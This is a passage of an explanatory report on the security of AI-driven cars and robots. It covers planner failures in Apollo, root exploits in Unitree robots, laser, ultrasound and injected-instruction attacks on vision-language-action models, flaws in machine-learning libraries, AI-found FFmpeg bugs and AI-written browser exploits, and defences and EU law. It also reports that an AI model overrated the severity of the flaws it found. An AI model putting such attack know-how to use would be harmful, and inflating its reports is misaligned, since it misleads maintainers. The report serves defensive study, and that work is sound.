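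The 520 cases are about 2.5% of the tests, but the fuzzer searched for dangerous situations, so this figure doesn't estimate how often Apollo fails on the road. The study also did not test attacks. To exploit one of these flaws, an attacker would have to create the traffic situation that triggers it, which may be easy if the flaw needs only a stationary car and much harder if it depends on precise timing.

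In one failure, Apollo never removed the imaginary wall it places at a stop line to make the car stop. Only the part of the planner that handles stop signs could remove the wall, but the planner switched to ordinary lane following if the car recalculated its route after its front had crossed the line.

In another test, Apollo hit a stationary car that it had detected reliably from about 20 metres away. At its maximum braking of 6 m/s², Apollo's vehicle should have stopped in about 6.5 metres. These figures imply a speed of about 32 km/h, at which braking at only 2 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The software that smoothed the vehicle's path for comfort had prevented it from braking hard enough.

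### Taking over walking robots

Attackers can take over some commercial robots through the feature that connects the robots to Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found in four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within Bluetooth range could send a malicious network name, which the robot ran as a command with root access, much as the Wyze cameras did. Encrypting the Bluetooth connection did not prevent this because the keys were built into the firmware and had become public.

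According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), all Unitree models used firmware derived from the same code, which helps explain why one flaw affected several of them. The researchers warned that an infected robot could attack others nearby, but their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Unitree announced on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to get root access to Unitree's G1 humanoid, one over a local network and one over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth attack could reach the computer that controls walking, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). It combined a buffer overflow with another fault in the Wi-Fi setup script, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), so Unitree had left a similar weakness in the same feature.

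*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot with only two machines in one room. Unitree closed part of the Bluetooth route by making its cloud service check who owned a robot before releasing that robot's key. When the flaws became public, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them.

Laflamme says an attacker could tamper with the movement of the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms, and switch off its collision detection. Both are reasonable to expect from someone with root access to the computer that controls walking, but the published accounts don't describe a test of either. The evidence for control of a machine's movement is therefore stronger for the 2018 Tesla, which the researchers steered.

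### Models that produce the movements themselves

Some newer robots have no separate planner. Instead, a vision-language-action model turns camera pictures and an instruction, such as "put the block in the bowl", directly into the robot's movements. An error in the picture can therefore affect the movement without passing through any rules about what the robot should do.

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four such models against eight physical attacks on cameras and microphones, which used lasers, projected light, ultrasound or electromagnetic interference. None of the attacks exploited a software vulnerability, but the results indicate how a model might respond if malicious software corrupted its input in a similar way.

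The researchers simulated the attacks on four sets of tasks, then carried them out on a real robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The table shows how often a model called pi0 completed its task. The simulated rates are averages over the four sets, with camera attacks at their strongest setting.

| Attack | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 |
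| Laser that blinds the camera | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected picture | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 76% | 3 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes from interference | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Missing part of the picture from interference | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| Noise that drowns out the instruction | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Added instruction not to move | 78% | 9 of 10 |

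For this model, most of the camera attacks caused failures far more often on the real arm than in simulation, although Lu and colleagues describe the real and simulated results as strongly aligned. The projected picture had little effect in simulation but caused nine failures in ten attempts on the real arm. Another model, pi0-fast, failed every real test with a camera attack, although several of the same attacks had little effect on it in simulation. The real rates are imprecise because the real tests used only ten attempts per attack and a different task, but the difference is large enough that a good result in this simulator is weak evidence of safety.

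The success rate also measures whether the robot completes its task, not whether it causes harm, so stopping and hitting somebody both count as failures. In the real-world tests, the arm dropped objects, collided with its surroundings, picked up the wrong things or moved erratically.

Adding attacked pictures to the training data made the models more resistant in simulation but lowered their performance on clean pictures by about 3%. OpenVLA, one of the models, had failed almost every task under moderate blur, and after this training it completed between 8% and 67% of them. When part of the picture was missing, it still failed nearly every task in two of the four sets. The training and the test used the same six kinds of camera attack, so the results do not show how the models would cope with a new kind. The researchers did not report testing the improved models on the real arm.

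### Limits on commands

A limit on steering or speed can reduce the harm from a false command, whether the cause is an intruder, a planning error or a damaged picture. For a car, a sensible limit depends strongly on speed. If the front wheels turn by a small angle δ, the sideways acceleration is roughly

a = v² × δ / L

where v is the speed, δ is in radians and L is the distance between the axles. Take L as 3 metres and δ as 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees. At 8 km/h, the sideways acceleration is a barely noticeable 0.016 m/s². At 108 km/h, it is 3 m/s², about 180 times as much. A car can therefore safely allow large steering movements while parking but only tiny ones on a motorway.

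A car with a constant sideways acceleration a moves about ½ × a × t² sideways in t seconds. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. At 3 m/s², it reaches the line after about 0.7 seconds. If the steering unit limited the acceleration to 0.5 m/s², the car would take about 1.8 seconds. These estimates ignore tyre slip and the time the wheels take to turn.

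With a limit that strict, the car could not follow a bend with a radius of less than 1,800 metres at 108 km/h, or swerve around an obstacle. A looser limit would leave the driver less time to react. The car could use a map to vary the limit, but an attacker might then falsify the map or the car's position.

The limit also has to be set where the intruder can't change it, such as in the steering unit. In the Tesla tests, the intruder's control stopped at about 8 km/h in one mode but had no speed limit in cruise control. A limit that depends on the driving mode is weak if the compromised computer can misreport the mode. The limit would be harder to bypass if the steering unit read the speed from the wheels.

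For a robot arm, limits on speed and force serve the same purpose. Halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which makes a collision less dangerous. The arm could still drop an object or pick up the wrong one.

### Independent safety controllers

A safety controller checks commands against its own information and can block them or stop the machine. An emergency brake that measured the distance to the car ahead could have prevented the Apollo collision, because it would not have depended on the software planning a comfortable ride.

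The controller remains useful after an intrusion only if it runs on a separate computer that the main one can't reprogram. On a robot, an intruder with root access may be able to switch off collision detection that runs on the walking computer, but a separate controller could still cut power to the joints. Separate hardware is not enough by itself, because Tesla's gateway was a separate chip with its own firmware and still forwarded the false steering angles.

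The controller also needs its own sensors, because malware in a shared lidar could feed false data to both the controller and the planner. Separate sensors add cost, and the system needs a way to decide which readings to trust when they disagree.

Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm bolted to a table, but a walking robot may fall if it loses power, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway exit may cause a crash. A very cautious controller would also give attackers another way to stop the machine, as the cardboard boxes did with Apollo. For a car, slowing down and steering to a safe place is often better than stopping at once, but the controller must then do some planning of its own, which makes it more complicated and more likely to contain flaws.

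### Whether a driver can always intervene

Tesla's claim that a driver can easily override Autopilot is most convincing for the attack Tesla was responding to, because an attentive driver can see the junction and may notice the car heading for the wrong lane. It is less convincing for an intruder who turns the wheel suddenly at high speed. Assuming the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² moves 3.4 metres in that time, almost the width of a lane. Under the stricter limit of 0.5 m/s², it moves less than 0.6 metres and stays in its lane.

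The driver must also be able to overpower the steering motor. Keen Lab did not report how much force this took or whether a driver could regain control during the gamepad attack. Braking would reduce the speed of a crash but would not immediately return the car to its lane.

A robotaxi may have nobody at the wheel. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones, though they were not blocking its way. It called for remote help twice, which made the situation worse, and the trip was delayed more than ten minutes until a road crew arrived. The cause was never officially explained, and there is no sign of an attack, but the case shows that remote help can be slow even when the car is standing still.

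## Finding, repairing and containing the flaws

Independent safety controllers and limits on steering reduce the harm after an attacker has used a flaw, but developers would rather find and repair the flaw first. They have good tools for finding crashes but much weaker ones for finding wrong answers. Many projects also already receive more reports than their maintainers can handle.

### Why fuzzers miss wrong answers

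A fuzzer that keeps the inputs that reach new code works well on an image decoder, but it gets almost no guidance from a neural network. The program multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, so pictures of a cat and a lorry run the same code with different values. The first valid picture covers nearly all of that code. Later pictures reach nothing new, even if the model gets them badly wrong, so the fuzzer can only make random changes, and a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values to change.

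Somebody also has to supply the right answer, as Stevens and colleagues did for steered fuzzing by starting with a photograph of a face.

### What goes wrong in machine-learning libraries

Fuzzing is more useful for the libraries around a model. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 683 flaws that developers had fixed by September 2021 in seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy. The table gives the paper's count for each kind of flaw, and the last column adds what a fuzzer would need to detect it.

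| Symptom | Flaws | What a fuzzer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation fault, a crash from invalid memory access | 178 | Nothing extra |
| Other crash | 139 | Nothing extra |
| Excessive use of memory or other resources | 208 | A limit on memory and time |
| Unexpected result | 152 | The right answer |
| Unclear | 6 | – |

More than a fifth of the flaws, 152 of 683, could therefore escape a fuzzer that looks only for crashes and exhausted resources.

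A larger study, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), covers 3,049 flaws in TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe up to January 2023. The two studies overlap, so adding their totals would count some flaws twice. Both teams searched the projects' records for words such as "overflow" and checked the results by hand. They counted memory leaks and calculation errors as vulnerabilities, and did not show that an attacker could exploit every flaw they counted.

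Missing checks were a leading cause of flaws in both studies. A library function usually receives a tensor, a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, and may not check that the tensor's size and shape are valid. Of the flaws that Lai and colleagues classed as specific to deep learning, 97% came from missing checks on tensors or on an algorithm's settings. Harzevili and colleagues found that the most common repair was to add a check on a tensor or array.

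Adding a check may take only one line, but developers first have to work out where it belongs. Lai and colleagues found that many patches described the symptom without the cause, and that few came with instructions for reproducing the fault. Some faults appear only on certain graphics cards, and others depend on another company's code. In one case, an OpenCV developer added a check to prevent a crash with an Intel plugin, but the check made the program much slower and could produce wrong results, so the developers had to patch it again.

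Official counts of flaws depend partly on how well each project records them. The public CVE catalogue had 443 entries for the five frameworks in the larger study, and 407 were for TensorFlow, the only one of the five that published its own security advisories. Keras and Caffe had no entries, although the researchers found 115 flaws in the code of those two frameworks.

Counts from 2025 and 2026 need similar care because databases add old flaws as new entries. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2805* (2026) appeared in July 2026 but describes a flaw in OpenCV up to version 3.3, which dates from 2017. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2796* (2026), published the same day, describes a missing check where OpenCV calls a PNG library, a flaw originally listed for Android 10. Other entries describe newer flaws, such as Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53644* (2025), which covers one in OpenCV 4.10 and 4.11 that let a crafted JPEG corrupt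 memory.

### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

The media library FFmpeg had been tested far more than most software. Google (2014) reported fuzzing it continuously for two years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a flaw in FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years.

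The flaw was in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. The decoder kept a table showing which slice each part of the frame belonged to, and used 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". But it set no upper limit on slice numbers. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice had the same number as the empty entries. The decoder then treated a part of the picture that didn't exist as a neighbour, and wrote outside its buffer.

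Real videos use only a few slices per frame. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. Code coverage would have marked the line as tested, but the flaw depended on a slice count that the tests never reached.

The model had the source code and a working copy of the program, so it could look for possible flaws in the code and test them. The researchers assigned different files to different copies of the model, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, also found flaws in the decoders for two other video formats. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of the flaws.

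This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but FFmpeg's developers publicly thanked the company for patches that worked. The 16-year-old flaw let an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By November, its published records included memory errors in three image libraries (ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR) and the subtitle library libass. Xiao and colleagues had found a flaw in OpenEXR nine years earlier. The records included none for OpenCV, but Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends, so some findings may be unpublished.

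About two thirds of the roughly 95 published CVE records describe reading or writing outside a buffer, or using memory after the program releases it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on such errors partly because an existing tool can confirm them reliably. The models also found logic errors, such as faulty certificate checks, which may not cause a crash. But none of the records describes a flaw that makes a machine-learning framework give wrong predictions, so they provide little evidence that AI has solved the harder problem of finding such flaws.

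### More reports than repairs

Anthropic reports flaws to open-source projects much faster than the projects fix them. The May figures below come from Openwall (2026), which quoted the dashboard at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Projects | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the projects patched about three. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even with no new reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic may miss some patches and some reports may be false or describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

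Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), an account of the company's programme for finding such flaws, reports that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking and patching them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Other projects have the same problem on a smaller scale. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* counts 2,036 potential bugs across 70 projects, including the media library GPAC. The projects had accepted fixes for 466, or 23%, and another 213 fixes were waiting for approval. The page doesn't specify how the company found the bugs.

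FFmpeg's developers were under pressure from security reports before Mythos Preview. In *fuzzer and security issues*, Michael (2025) told the project's mailing list in August that a public fuzzing service listed 17 unresolved security flaws in FFmpeg. He also mentioned fully AI-generated reports from Google's Big Sleep tool, and said the stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late.

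The dispute became public that autumn. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* describes a Big Sleep report about a decoder for a 1995 video game. FFmpeg's maintainers asked whether a trillion-dollar company should search volunteers' code for flaws without supplying fixes. According to TechSpot, Google starts a 90-day countdown to publication whether or not a patch is ready, and argues that this speeds up repairs. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard defended publication because it keeps users informed.

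Both sides have a reasonable case. A flaw in an obscure decoder matters if a service accepts any format FFmpeg can open, because an attacker can choose the format. But volunteers don't have more time to fix a flaw just because there is a deadline. FFmpeg's thanks to Anthropic suggest that a report with a working patch is much more welcome, although someone still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything.

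### How many findings are serious

By November, outside security firms hired by Anthropic had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that a project might decide not to fix. More than 60% of the reports sent to maintainers had not gone through this review.

Maintainers rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared published findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of five vulnerabilities reported in it, one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

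The totals were also hard to reconcile. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had criticized the company in June for asking readers to trust figures without giving details. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. The evidence supports his view, but not an exact count of serious vulnerabilities.

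### Attackers can use the same models

A model that finds a flaw can also help exploit it. Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training also obtained working exploits overnight.

The researchers expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did with fuzzing, because developers can find flaws before releasing their code. They accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term, which is why Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers. In May, however, Anthropic expected similar models to become widely available soon.

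Publishing a patch also carries a risk, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Faster discovery therefore helps people who update quickly and may harm those who don't. Hacktron's attack on OpenAI's forum succeeded through a flaw that libheif's developers had already fixed.

### Who repairs a decoder inside another product

A door camera may contain a decoder that came with OpenCV, which came with the chip supplier's software kit. Even after the decoder's developers fix their code, the camera stays vulnerable until OpenCV includes the new version, the chip supplier updates its kit, the camera company releases new firmware and the owner installs it.

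Suppose the decoder's developers take two weeks to fix the flaw, the average Anthropic gives for serious bugs. If OpenCV and the chip supplier together need another month, the camera company spends two months testing, and the owner takes a month to install the update, the whole repair takes about four and a half months. By comparison, attackers were exploiting the LMDeploy flaw within 13 hours of its disclosure.

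Flawed bundled copies can go unnoticed for even longer. The JPEG flaw in OpenCV became public in July 2025, when a fix was already available. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49252 · Julia · Opencv Jll* (2026) shows that a database first listed the flaw for the Julia programming language's OpenCV package in June 2026, almost 11 months later.

Open-source licences usually disclaim any duty to repair the code. The company that sells the finished product is best placed to take responsibility for repairs, because it chose the components and can send updates to its customers. To do this, it needs a software bill of materials, which lists each product's components and their versions.

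Devices often stay unpatched even when their makers know about a flaw. The maker earns nothing from updating a camera it sold four years ago, and the chip supplier may no longer support the software kit. A failed update can disable a device that nobody can easily reach. A new decoder or framework can also slightly change the AI model's input or arithmetic, so the maker has to retest the model's accuracy as well as check that the device starts. Reusing old code can bring flaws into new products, as with the Wi-Fi flaw that returned in Wyze's V4.

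### How severity scores treat a wrong answer

Companies often use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, each as none, low or high. A bug whose only effect is a wrong prediction harms only integrity. The table applies the version 3.1 formula to easy attacks that require no account.

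| Effect | Attack over a network | Malicious file that a user must open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, integrity harm rated low | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Wrong answer, integrity harm rated high | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Full takeover | 9.8 | 7.8 |

If a company first repairs every flaw scoring 7 or more, one judgement about integrity may decide whether it treats a wrong-answer bug as urgent or postpones it. The scorer usually works on the library and doesn't know what each customer uses it for, so can't tell whether a wrong label would misfile a holiday photograph or unlock a door. The scoring system lets customers adjust a score for their own use, but public databases usually show only the general score.

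Even a single memory flaw can receive very different scores. Exploit Intel lists OpenCV's JPEG flaw at 9.8 and describes it as an easy attack over a network. Positive Technologies, using a newer version of the scoring system, gives it 6.6 and describes it as a difficult local attack. A company that decodes pictures from the public should treat the flaw as reachable over a network, whichever score it sees.

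### Decoding in a separate process

Because repairs take time, a service should limit what an attacker can do with an unfixed flaw. It can run its decoder in a separate process, which has its own memory. The main program passes the uploaded file to this process and receives pixels back. The operating system blocks the process from using the network, opening other files or starting other programs.

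An attacker who takes over the decoder can then return false pixels but can't directly change the weights, the threshold or another program's results. This removes most of the benefit of the attack, since someone who uploads a picture can already choose what it shows. But the attacker could still give the model a different picture from the one people see. The service also needs a fresh process for each user, or at least for each customer, so that one person's file can't affect the next person's picture.

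The main program still has to check the picture's dimensions and the amount of data. If the two processes share memory, the main program should copy the pixels before checking them, so that a compromised decoder can't change them afterwards. The 36-million-byte photograph in the section on decoders would take 3.6 milliseconds to copy at an assumed 10 gigabytes a second. Starting a new process for each file might add several milliseconds. These delays would hardly matter to someone uploading a photograph, but a robot that processes 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each.

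Other protections also have moderate drawbacks, such as the 3% to 10% slowdown from error-correcting memory. Isolation is worth a similar slowdown for a service that accepts files from strangers, but it is much less useful for a camera wired directly to its own computer.

### Memory-safe languages

If the FFmpeg decoder had been written in a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java, the flaw would have stopped the decoder instead of letting it overwrite other data. The attacker could still have interrupted the service.

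Memory-safe languages also let programmers switch off some protections, for example to communicate directly with hardware. Carlini and colleagues found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the program that separates customers on a cloud computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the error was in a section where some protections were switched off.

Rewriting everything in a memory-safe language would be very expensive. Lai and colleagues counted about 2.3 million lines of C and C++ in TensorFlow, 1.4 million in OpenCV and 1.2 million in PyTorch. Decoders are a sensible place to start because they read files from strangers and are much smaller than a whole framework. But a rewritten decoder may still decode an image incorrectly, and memory safety would not have prevented the scaling and transparency attacks or the faulty converter that reduced MobileNet's accuracy.

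### Giving each program fewer rights

Least privilege, or giving each program only the access it needs, extends the separation suggested earlier for the Wyze camera. A door camera that accepts uploaded photographs of residents could divide the work as follows.

| Program | Can read | Can change | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | One picture | Its own pixels | No |
| Detector | Pixels, weights and labels | Its own scores | No |
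| Alert program | Scores and threshold | Nothing stored | To send alerts |
| Updater | Signed updates | Weights, labels and threshold | To fetch updates |

These restrictions add almost no delay, but developers have to design the programs to work separately. The updater becomes the most valuable target, so it should be small and accept only updates with a valid signature. The decoder should never run with root access, because that would usually let an attacker override all these limits.

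### When two checks share a flaw

A system can also compare the results of two models or sensors. Suppose each of two detectors misses one visitor in 50, and the camera sends an alert if either detects a person. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one visitor in 2,500. Running both takes roughly twice the computation and produces more false alarms, because either detector can cause one.

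The calculation changes if both detectors receive pixels from the same decoder. Let q be the chance that a fault in the decoder hides the visitor from both, and let p₁ and p₂ be each detector's chance of missing a visitor in a good picture. The chance that both miss is

q + (1 − q) × p₁ × p₂

When q is 1%, the camera misses about one visitor in 96 instead of one in 2,500. In an attack, q can be close to 100%, because the attacker chooses an input that triggers the shared fault. The JPEG that hid a face from OpenCV was one such input.

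Using two decoders helps only if they contain different code. Two image libraries with different names may rely on the same JPEG library, and two models may share a framework, graphics card or settings file. To get a useful second opinion, an engineer has to trace both paths from the sensor to the decision and look for anything they share, including the program that compares the answers.

Separate sensors are more independent, as in Hallyburton and colleagues' comparison of lidar with cameras, but they can also disagree when there is no attack, for example because of fog or glare.

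### Legal duties in Europe

European law increasingly makes companies responsible for flaws in the products they sell. The main laws cover different products and take effect at different times.

| Law | Main products covered | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Most connected hardware and software | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: other main duties | The same products | 11 December 2027 |
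| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 155, in the EU | New vehicle types | July 2022 |
| UN Regulation 155, in the EU | All new vehicles in the categories covered | July 2024 |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers home security cameras. Manufacturers must already report a flaw that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it and send more details within 72 hours. From December 2027, they must also check the components they use, keep a software bill of materials and repair flaws throughout a support period. This period lasts at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

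A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. A volunteer who publishes a decoder non-commercially does not have a manufacturer's duties. The reporting rule also covers products already on the market. But the duty to supply repairs generally doesn't apply to a camera sold before December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies it, so many old devices can legally stay unpatched.

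Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, so the duty covers attacks whose only effect is a wrong answer. The article names adversarial examples and tampering with training data, and lists backup systems as one way to improve robustness. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to the dates in the table.

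The Act's high-risk category for remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so Article 15 may not cover a face check for opening a bank account. It may also not cover a home camera that only detects people, but the Cyber Resilience Act still applies.

Cars have separate rules under UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to show that they manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. Manufacturers must monitor and respond to attacks, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation requires an organised process and appropriate protection, but no particular defence, such as an independent steering limit. It applies only in countries that have adopted it, and the United States has not.
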